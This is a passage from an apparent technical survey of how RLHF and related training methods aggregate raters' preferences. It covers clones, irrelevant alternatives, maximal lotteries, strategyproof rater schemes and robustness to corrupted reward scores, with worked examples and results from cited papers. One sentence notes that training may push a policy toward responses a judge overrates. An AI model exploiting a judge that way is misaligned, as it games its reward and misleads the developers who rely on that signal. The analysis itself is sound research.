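| | Share | Reward for $y_0$ | Reward for $y_1$ | Reward for $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each other agent | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

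With fixed rewards, $y_0$ wins because the central agent likes it so much. To get the pairwise preferences, Vojnović puts the same rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. The central agent prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ with probability 0.998, and each of the others prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.73. The weighted probability that $y_0$ beats $y_1$ is therefore

$$0.25 \times 0.998 + 0.75 \times 0.27 \approx 0.45$$

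So $y_1$ beats $y_0$ 55% of the time and $y_2$ 57% of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and the agents settle on it. Raising the central agent's reward from 6 to 60 wouldn't change this outcome, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Under the first rule, $y_0$ wins whenever that reward is above 3, so an agent can gain influence by rescaling its rewards.

In this example, the difference depends on using raw rewards, although Vojnović attributes it to whether the comparison distribution is fixed. If the agents instead used win rates against a shared fixed distribution, $y_1$ would win for any such distribution, because its weighted win rate is higher than $y_0$'s and $y_2$'s against every possible opponent. A fixed comparison distribution makes a rule sensitive to reward size only if the reward, unlike a win rate, is uncapped.

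An experiment tested the fixed-reward rule on three copies of a small language model, each trained toward a different human-rated quality. Every prompt had two candidate responses. On prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums ranked the two differently, the collective policy favoured the response with the higher weighted sum 94% of the time when one agent's extra weight came from a weak penalty, and 93% of the time when it came from extra attention. These results support the formula for the weights, but the experiment did not test the pairwise rule or the models' freely written responses.

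### When each criterion can be cyclic

Every sum of scores assumes that each voter can score responses consistently. A judge that compares responses on one criterion at a time may still produce cycles on that criterion, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Blackwell* with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Judging each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than giving one verdict on the whole checklist, but did not eliminate them.

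A maximal lottery handles cycles on one criterion, but it doesn't extend directly to several. Suppose response A always beats response B on one criterion and always loses to it on another. A policy that writes each half the time wins only 25% of comparisons in the worst case, when the opponent always writes A and the comparison uses the first criterion. If the opponent must choose first, the policy can copy it and win 50% on both criteria. With one criterion, the minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play makes no difference, and self-play training relies on this.

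Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the order, with the policy moving first. They define the maximum-entropy Blackwell winner as the policy that maximizes

$$V(\pi) = \min_k \min_{\pi'} \Big[P_k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where $P_k(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the policy's win rate against an opponent $\pi'$ on criterion $k$. The KL penalty applies to the opponent, which keeps it close to the reference policy. It also gives the worst opponent a simple form:

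$$\pi'(y') \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{-P_k(\pi \succ y')/\beta}$$

This is the reference policy with extra weight on responses that often beat $\pi$, so there is no second model to train. For each prompt, the training algorithm, PROSPER, samples responses from the current and reference policies, finds the criterion on which the current policy does worst, and reinforces responses that do well on that criterion.

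As a voting rule, this protects the worst-served voter and ignores how many voters agree. Suppose each camp in the 60/40 example is treated as one criterion and the opponent faces no KL penalty. The best policy then writes A half the time and B half the time, and it would do the same if the camps were 99% and 1%. That may suit a checklist on which every item is essential, but it is hard to defend as a way to combine raters' preferences.

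Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that each had their own checklist. The baseline in the table adds up weighted scores for the checklist items, and the single-verdict version of PROSPER uses one overall comparison from the judge.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
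| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beat the weighted-sum baseline, but that baseline scored responses separately, while PROSPER's judge compared them in pairs. The comparison with the single-verdict version better isolates the benefit of separate criteria. PROSPER beat that version by 5.0 points on Arena-Hard but by no meaningful margin on AlpacaEval. None of these comparisons shows how much of the gain came from handling cycles, because PROSPER also concentrates training on each prompt's weakest criterion, which could help even if every criterion were transitive.

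## Adding a copy or an irrelevant response

The list of responses that raters compare, or that a policy samples, is partly an accident. A model may phrase one answer in fifty ways and another in two, and a developer may include a weak response that nobody would want as output. Social choice theory has two standard tests of whether such accidents change the result. Both assume that every pairwise verdict stays the same when the list changes, so they test the rule rather than the judge. (The decoy effects discussed earlier change the verdicts themselves.)

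### Clones and irrelevant alternatives

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed the first test, independence of clones, in 1987. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them, even if some are better than others. A voting rule passes if removing one clone, while another remains, never changes whether a clone wins or which outsider wins.

The second test is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two responses to depend only on how each rater ranks those two.

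In the 60/40 example, C is relevant to both tests. Every rater places B and C next to each other, so they are clones, and C has no effect on how anyone ranks A against B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. With C, Borda and a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly spread comparisons both put B first, because B wins easily against C, so each method fails both tests.

Failing Arrow's test is less serious than failing the clone test. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking can pass his test, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one voter a dictator, so every reasonable rule of this kind fails it. Some rules do pass the clone test, including maximal lotteries, which are discussed later.

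Copeland's rule, which results from majority labels, puts A first in the 60/40 example with or without C, but it fails the clone test in the three-rater cycle. There, each response beats one other, so all three tie. If an exact duplicate of B is added and a tie counts as half a win, A scores 2, each copy of B scores 1.5 and C scores 1. A now wins outright because the response it beats appears twice.

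### Near-copies in reward learning

Language models rarely write the same long response twice, but they often write the same answer in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the clone test to this case. It represents each response as a point in space and assumes that raters value nearby points almost equally. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two near-copies almost the same reward. This is stricter than Tideman's test in one respect, because it limits changes to all the rewards and not only to the winner.

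The standard Bradley–Terry fit fails this test. The proof uses three groups of raters, and a later experiment in the paper applies the same pattern of preferences to descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Forty percent of raters prefer romance, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. Individual choices are slightly noisy. The table gives each description's win rates and their total, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

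| | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Total | Total with food listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Art | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Food | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The fitted rewards have the same order as the totals, so romance comes first when each description appears once. Listing food twice puts art first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed, because food usually loses to art and usually beats romance.

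Developers can deal with exact copies by merging their data before fitting. Near-copies are harder, because merging them requires a cutoff, and a response just outside the cutoff would still count in full.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight $w(y)$, which is the share of the response space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other listed response. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\log \sigma(r(y)-r(y')) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

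The second term is the penalty on squared rewards mentioned earlier. Minimizing this loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, $\sum_{y'} w(y')P(y \succ y')$. If the three Paris descriptions start with a weight of one third each and food is then copied, the two copies split food's one third. Romance still scores 0.53 and art still scores 0.50, so the order doesn't change.

Adding a near-copy shifts the weights a little. In the paper's illustration, the response space is a unit square, and three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy has a weight of 0.395 and the third response now has only 0.025, but their total of 0.42 is close to the third response's earlier weight of 0.375. As the near-copy moves closer to the third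 response, the total approaches 0.375. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies.

### What the weights depend on

The repair doesn't necessarily help in the 60/40 example. C is a clone of B in Tideman's sense, but it isn't a near-copy, because every rater prefers B to C. Even if the weighting places B and C close together, giving A a weight of 0.5 and B and C 0.25 each, B still wins with a weighted Borda score of 0.575 to A's 0.55. A comes first only if C's weight is below 0.2, the same threshold that applied to C's share of the samples during training.

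The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues observe that with this method, the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must instead specify which responses count as close. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may be close in a standard text embedding, although raters would judge them very differently. The weight also measures how much space surrounds a response, not how good or likely it is, so one incoherent response far from all the others could receive a large weight and strongly affect the ranking.

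The Paris experiment tested the method with simulated raters. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and judged them as a visitor with one of the three sets of interests. The original dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions about food, art and romance. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, to act as a clone of food. With the standard fit, this addition changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, as the table above would predict. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same.

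Procaccia and colleagues chose the raters' preferences and the duplicated topic to produce a reversal, and they acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't indicate how often clones matter in practice. The proof also assumes enough comparisons of every pair to know the true win rates, whereas in many datasets each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative, but that again requires deciding which responses are similar.

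### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem with copies. In its version of the red and blue buses example, half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should leave "dog" with half the choices. But a model that satisfies Luce's condition and gives all three words equal rewards predicts one third for each.

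Xu and colleagues say that RLHF assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates it. Both are right because they mean different conditions. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's condition, since the predicted odds between two responses depend only on those two responses' rewards. Fitting the rewards violates Arrow's condition, since adding response C can reverse the fitted order of A and B.

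The mismatch that concerns Xu and colleagues harms reward learning when raters pick a favourite from three or more responses. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of response and 40% want another, and a query shows two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The 60% split evenly between the first two responses, which get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. The third response's fitted reward is then higher by $\ln(4/3)$, about 0.29, although most raters prefer the other kind. If every query had shown one response of each kind, the majority's kind would have got the higher reward.

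This is vote splitting, as in a plurality election, and here copies hurt the response they resemble. Under Borda, copies instead help whichever response beats them most often.

Xu and colleagues also work out how large a majority must be to survive the splitting. Suppose a fraction $\zeta$ of the sampled responses are of the majority's kind, each query shows $k$ samples, and raters don't care which response of their preferred kind they get. The reward model then favours the minority's kind if the majority's share of the raters is below

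$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

For pairs, this threshold is one half, so any majority wins. With four responses per query and $\zeta = 0.8$, it is 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. The threshold rises with $\zeta$, so the problem is worse when the model already writes mostly what the majority wants.

To test this, they collected answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate raters who preferred an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs matched the raters' choices in about 70% of test comparisons. When each query instead had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the match rate fell below 50%. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were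 split among three answers, so each was chosen only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

Splitting such a choice into pairs, with the winner beating each of the three losers, doesn't solve the problem. In 100 queries, the GPT-3.5 answer would win 30 times and gain 90 pairwise victories over GPT-4 answers, while GPT-4 answers would gain only 70 over it. Full rankings would avoid this if raters who want informative answers rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer.

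Some training methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of raters' preferences, uses the log-probability of a text as its reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that has 10 equally good phrasings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. Matching the pairwise votes makes each phrasing of the first answer 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. If we ignore the method's KL penalty, the answers' total probabilities are in a ratio of 15 to 100, so the policy gives the more popular answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

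### Copies in sampled groups

Training on win rates within a group avoids this dependence on the number of phrasings. Suppose the policy writes response $z$ with probability $q$, and we replace $z$ with exact copies $z_1, \dots, z_k$ whose probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_k$ add up to $q$. Every rater treats the copies as they treated $z$, and copies tie with each other. The expected win rate of any other response $y$ is then

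$$\sum_{y' \ne z} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') + \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,P(y \succ z_i) = \sum_{y' \ne z} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') + q\,P(y \succ z) = W_\pi(y)$$

Each copy also has the same win rate as $z$ had. It is compared with a copy with probability $q$ and ties, just as $z$ tied with itself. In any group, two copies produce the same comparisons as two samples of $z$ would, so dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect in both cases. The multiplicative update described earlier then multiplies every copy's probability by the same factor, and their total probability changes exactly as that of $z$ would have.

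The result holds only if the reward treats copies alike, so a diversity bonus that counts rewordings as different answers would break it. A network may also learn more slowly about an answer with many phrasings if it has to learn each phrasing separately.

Extra copies that add probability do change win rates. Suppose the policy writes A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. The win rates are 0.555 for A and 0.505 for B. Splitting C's 10% among three phrasings leaves these win rates unchanged. But if two new phrasings of C are added, each initially as likely as the original, C's total share rises to 25% after rescaling. The win rates become 0.563 for A and 0.588 for B, and training favours B. The effect is temporary in this example, because C becomes rarer as training continues.

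Adding copies of a response to a GRPO group cannot reverse the order of two other responses if each response has a fixed scalar score, but it can when GDPO normalizes several rewards separately.

The result also changes when opponents are drawn uniformly from a fixed list. Each entry counts equally, however often the policy would write it, so each copy of a response gives that response more weight. If the list contains A, B and C once each, B has the highest average win rate. If B appears four times, C makes up only one sixth of the list, and A overtakes B, 0.583 to 0.567. The Paris example works the same way, because its fit gives every listed description equal weight.

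Removing exact duplicates can therefore create a clone problem. Suppose a policy gives the same one-word answer in 60 of 100 samples and an essay in the other 40, each worded differently. Drawing opponents from all 100 samples preserves the 60–40 ratio. After deduplication, only one short answer and 40 essays remain, so essays make up about 98% of the opponents. If the comparison data is meant to reflect what the policy writes, it is safer to keep the duplicates or record how often each one occurred.

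### Maximal lotteries and near-copies

The same calculation shows why exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery. If no response beats the lottery more than half the time before a response is split into copies, none does afterward, because the win rates are the same. The copies can share the original's probability in any proportion. Adding a copy to a list also makes no difference, because the lottery's probabilities are based on win rates rather than how often a response is listed.

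Maximal lotteries also pass Tideman's test. When voters always rank two clones side by side, every other response has the same win rate against both, so how the clones compare with each other affects only how they split their combined probability. In the 60/40 example, the lottery always chooses A, with or without C.

Near-copies are less predictable because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the lottery always chooses A. Then a near-copy A′ joins the list, and it beats A 50.1% of the time but loses to B 50.1% of the time. The three now form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery gives each of them one third. B's probability rises from 0 to one third, although the win rates of A and A′ against B differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

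This jump is possible because A and B were almost tied. If the lottery was unique before the addition, a close enough near-copy barely changes the probabilities of the other responses or the combined probability of the original and its near-copy. How close it has to be depends on the margins. All of the original's probability can still move to the near-copy. If A has a clear lead over all the other responses but A′ beats A 50.1% of the time, the lottery switches entirely from A to A′. Users would hardly notice, since the two responses are nearly interchangeable.

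Regularization removes the jumps. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use a game of this kind to choose among AI models in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. They show that adding a strongly convex penalty makes the equilibrium unique and limits how far it can move when pairwise preferences change slightly. But some penalties can give a response more total probability when it is copied. One that they describe as common is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities, which favours spreading probability over more entries. If two responses always tie, this penalty gives each one half. Listing one of them twice gives each entry one third, so the copied response gets two thirds in total. A KL penalty avoids this if the copies split the original's probability in the reference policy.

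### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues list robustness to irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries. To test it, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters. They trained one policy with PPO on a Bradley–Terry reward and another with SPO, the self-play method described earlier, on win rates within each group. Neither run used a KL penalty.

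In the first two rows of the table, the raters have the same preferences as in the 60/40 example, with colours in place of A, B and C.

| Raters and options | PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 example, A and B only | Nearly always A | Nearly always A |
| 60/40 example, all three | Nearly always B | Nearly always A |
| Three-rater cycle | One arbitrary colour | About one third each |

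The first two rows confirm that Bradley–Terry training can reverse its choice when C appears. They are weak evidence that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives in general. A is the Condorcet winner with or without C, so any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner would have chosen A both times. The experiment didn't include a case in which the new option creates a cycle.

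Other parts of the method also contributed to the result for the cycle. To maintain exploration, the researchers drew 10% of each SPO batch uniformly from the three colours, so no colour could disappear from training. The algorithm as they describe it returns an even mixture of the policies from all training steps, rather than the final policy, which may still be cycling.

### When a new option creates a cycle

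*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and the organizers can't bring back a candidate they have rejected. The paper therefore looks for rules that satisfy regularity, the condition introduced earlier that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

In their counterexample, two of three voters prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery always chooses A. After C is added, the voters' full rankings are A > B > C, C > A > B and B > C > A. Each voter still ranks A and B in the same order, but the majority preferences now form a cycle and the lottery chooses each candidate with probability one third.

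| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who prefer A to B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of choosing A | 1 | 1/3 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0 | 1/3 |

B's probability rises from 0 to one third, so maximal lotteries violate regularity. They also violate Luce's condition, because the odds of A against B fall from 1:0 to 1:1.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim a different kind of independence, which they take from a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. It extends Arrow's condition to lotteries, so the collective preference between two lotteries over some set of options may depend only on how individuals compare lotteries over that set. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the comparison between "always A" and "always B" depends only on the first row of the table. The condition doesn't require the chosen probabilities to stay the same when a better challenger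 to A is added. Brandl and Brandt's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result partly because it doesn't require the collective preference to be transitive.

So the counterexample doesn't refute the theorem, but it rules out a broader reading of the colour experiment, in which adding an option never changes the probabilities of the others.

No rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner can satisfy regularity. In the cycle, each option loses to one of the others. When only those two are available, such a rule gives the loser a probability of zero, and under regularity, adding the third option cannot raise that probability. All three probabilities would therefore be zero, but they must add up to 1. Ghasemi and colleagues prove that random dictatorship is regular, because it reproduces the choices of raters with fixed rankings. However, it sometimes chooses an option that most voters rank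 last.

If majority comparisons are the standard, B's return is reasonable, because B beats C, the new response that beats A. But a policy that has converged on A during training may no longer generate B. If it later starts generating C, win-rate training will move it from A to C and may never bring B back.

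## Manipulation by raters, reward sources and the policy

The clone and irrelevant-alternative tests do not check whether the verdicts are correct. A rater may misreport a preference to steer the model, a reward source may return a corrupted score, and training may push the policy toward responses that the judge overrates. A rule that removes the incentive to lie can address only the first of these problems, because only the rater has a motive.

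### Why almost every rule rewards some lies

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a strategyproof rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite of those options.

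Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1977. Any strategyproof lottery rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, in each of which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two options can win. If the rule must also never choose an option when everyone prefers some other option, it must be a random dictatorship.

In the 60/40 example, the larger camp can gain by misreporting its ranking. Its true ranking is A > B > C, but Borda picks B. If the camp pretends to rank B last, A wins.

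| Reports | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Larger camp reports A > C > B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Smaller camp also reports C > B > A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

If members of the larger camp who make up a share $s$ of all raters lie, B's score is $0.7 - s/2$. This falls below A's score once $s$ exceeds 20%, so only a third of the larger camp has to lie. The lie can backfire, as the last row shows. The smaller camp prefers C to A, so it can respond by promoting C, and C then wins even though every rater considers it worse than B.

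Under a maximal lottery, no rater in this example has a reason to lie. The larger camp already gets A, and the smaller camp can't change the 60% majorities for A. In the three-rater cycle, however, a rater can gain by lying. If all three report honestly, the lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. If the rater who ranks A > B > C instead reports B > A > C, B becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If this rater values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8.

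### What one dishonest rater can cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each have their own linear reward over known features of a response. It shows that two methods designed for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fits a reward to each rater's labels and maximizes a cautious estimate of the average. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater.

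In the paper's example of the first method, rater 1 cares only about feature 1 and rater 2 only about feature 2. Response $a$ has features (½, ½) and response $b$ has (¾, 0). With honest reports, $a$ has the higher total, 1 against ¾, and rater 1 gets a utility of ½. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the reported total for $a$ falls to ½. The method then chooses $b$, which gives rater 1 a utility of ¾ and rater 2 a utility of 0.

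In the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the value of the policy. The proof uses a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Binary labels don't prevent this exaggeration. If the rater always picks the response with that feature, without the occasional inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the feature's fitted weight can become enormous. The damage is smaller when a developer pools all the labels into one Bradley–Terry fit. If $k$ raters each label every pair, one of them can change a Borda score by at most $1/k$, so a dishonest rater can change which response wins only when the scores are close.

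Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that honesty has a price. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, however much data it has. Random dictatorship illustrates this. Suppose each of ten raters has a personal favourite that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a compromise response is worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing a random rater's favourite gives an average utility of 0.1. (The bound requires many possible responses. With only $m$ of them and no negative utilities, picking one at random ignores every report and still achieves at least $1/m$ of the best average.)

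The paper's method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by making extra assumptions. It fits a reward to each rater's labels, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Suppose five raters put weights of −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 3 on a feature. The median is 0.2 and remains 0.2 if the last rater claims 300 instead of 3, whereas the mean would rise from 0.54 to about 60.

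The main assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With unlimited data, the method therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has two options, so raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The independence assumption is strong for language models, since longer answers, for example, are usually more detailed.

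A majority vote also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the policy adds the feature, although the average weight is −0.34. The method's guarantee of near-optimal average utility relies on the median being close to the mean.

With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss in average utility is on the order of

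$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

The factor of $k$ in the second term remains even if all the raters agree. To keep that term constant while going from one rater to 100, a developer would need 10,000 times as many comparisons from each rater. These are upper bounds, so fewer comparisons may be enough.

### Limiting a group's gain to its size

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a weaker requirement called population-bounded manipulability. Take all the raters whose favourite is $y$, and let $w$ be their share of the population. However they misreport, the probability of $y$ must stay at or below

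$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1, \quad \gamma_1 > 0$$

A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone. Borda fails this test in the 60/40 example, where 60% of raters can make A certain by lying, and maximal lotteries fail it even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship passes in the strictest form, with $\gamma_1 = 1$, but no method can compute it from pairwise comparisons. Every pair splits evenly if half of raters rank A > B > C and half rank C > B > A, and also if half rank B > A > C and half rank C > A > B, but the favourites are A and C in the first case and B and C in the second.

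The paper's method uses each response's worst pairwise result, $u_i = \min_{y} P(y_i \succ y)$. The share of raters whose favourite is $y_i$ cannot exceed $u_i$, because those raters choose it in every comparison. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $u_i$. In the 60/40 example, the values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the larger camp misreports its preferences as before, the values become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and A's probability falls to 43%.

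After any manipulation, the probability of the group's favourite is at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{w+1}{2}$$

where $u$ is the favourite's worst pairwise result when the group is honest. For the two camps in the example, the first bound is 60% and 40%, so neither can gain at all. The second bound is much looser and would let a group of 10% reach 55%. The requirement also differs from strategyproofness because it limits only the probability of the group's favourite. A group might still lie to replace its last choice with its second.

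In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group could gain an average of 6.1 percentage points by lying under standard RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and 0.09 points under a version of the method that leans somewhat toward the Condorcet winner. The purely proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model measured proportionality and win rates, but not manipulation.

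Such measurements can understate the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) discusses auction rules trained to have low regret, meaning that no bidder can gain much by misreporting. Training estimates regret by searching for profitable lies, and a weak search misses the best ones. A rule can therefore look strategyproof during training even though a stronger search would find profitable lies.

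### Lies and noise

Resistance to noise is different from resistance to lying. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that training still finds the maximal lottery when indifferent raters choose at random. This noise, like the randomly reversed verdicts in the image experiment, shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the equilibrium doesn't change.

Raters who lie do more damage with fewer wrong labels than random errors do, because they choose which labels to change. In the 60/40 example, A becomes the Borda winner if slightly more than 20% of raters lie about B and C. With comparisons spread evenly over three pairs, this changes only about 7% of the labels. If 7% of labels were flipped at random instead, the Borda scores would be 0.67 for B and 0.59 for A, and B would still win. A dictatorship, by contrast, is strategyproof but has no protection from the dictator's own mistakes.

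*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) considers the worst case among all preference probabilities within a set distance of the estimated ones. Planning for that case can limit the damage from wrong labels whatever their cause, but it doesn't remove a rater's reason to lie.

A KL penalty does limit what one rater can gain under Nash learning. The earlier stability result from Ma and colleagues, who cite Ezgi Korkmaz's 2026 work on regularization and voting axioms, assumes a penalty that stays smooth as a probability reaches zero. That excludes KL, but a direct argument shows that the KL-regularized equilibrium is stable too. If $k$ raters each judge every pair, one lie changes each pairwise probability by at most $1/k$. Subtracting the equilibrium conditions before and after the lie, and applying Pinsker's inequality, gives

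$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\pi^*(y) - \pi^*_{\text{lie}}(y)\big| \le \frac{1}{2\beta k}$$

For a rater whose utilities are between 0 and 1, this is also the most the rater can gain by lying. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,000 raters, the limit is 0.01, so the equilibrium is approximately strategyproof for individuals. If a share $s$ of raters coordinate their lies, the limit is $s/(2\beta)$. For 10% of raters, that is 1, which is already the largest gain possible. The limit also grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

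This protection comes from making the policy less responsive to every rater, honest or not. It is separate from the distortion guarantee that Halpern and colleagues describe for the regularized equilibrium, because that guarantee takes the preferences as given.

### One corrupted score in a group

A faulty reward source can do damage even if no one is manipulating it. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but a bug gives the worst one a score of 1,000. The table compares GRPO with GOPO's evenly spaced ranks.

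| Correct score | GRPO, correct scores | Ranks, correct scores | GRPO, after the bug | Ranks, after the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.34 | 2 | −0.575 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.577 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.67 | −0.580 | −2 |
| 1 | −1.34 | −2 | 1.732 | 2 |

GRPO limits the faulty response's advantage to 1.73 but erases the differences among the other three, so training suppresses the best response as much as the mediocre ones. Using ranks preserves those differences, but reinforces the worst response slightly more than GRPO does. Neither method detects the error. Dr. GRPO keeps the other responses one point apart but gives the faulty response an advantage of about 748, which could outweigh the rest of the batch.

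*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits for a group of $K$ scores. As one score grows, its GRPO advantage approaches $\sqrt{K-1}$, the ceiling given earlier, and each of the other advantages approaches $-1/\sqrt{K-1}$.

Replacing the mean with a robust centre such as the median doesn't solve the problem, because the outlier still inflates the spread. In the example, the median after the bug is 3.5. Dividing by the root-mean-square distance from it gives the faulty response 2 and all the others almost exactly 0. Li and colleagues therefore also cap each score's distance $u$ from the centre:

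$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

Small distances barely change, and no distance can exceed $\kappa$. With the median as the centre and $\kappa = 1$, the advantages become 0.62, −0.62 and −1.15 for the three correctly scored responses and 1.38 for the faulty one. (Their full method estimates the centre in a more elaborate way.)

This was tested on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses by shifting one score in each group by 16 standard deviations. GRPO kept 3.6% of the original contrast among the other responses, the robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the capped version kept 52%. The test is harsh because the standard deviation was calculated across all the saved scores, which makes it about seven times the typical spread within a group.

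The benefit in ordinary training is less clear. The full method had higher average accuracy than its baseline in all 20 mathematics comparisons, but it changes both the reward calculation and how the algorithm weights each response by its token probabilities. Tested separately, the new reward calculation raised average accuracy by 1.0 point and the new weighting raised it by 2.2 points. Together they raised it by 4.0 points.

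Clipping scores to a plausible range would also limit the effect of a score of 1,000, but it wouldn't correct wrong scores within that range. When there are several rewards, GDPO normalizes each one separately, which protects against a source that multiplies all its scores by 1,000.

### Influence in a network

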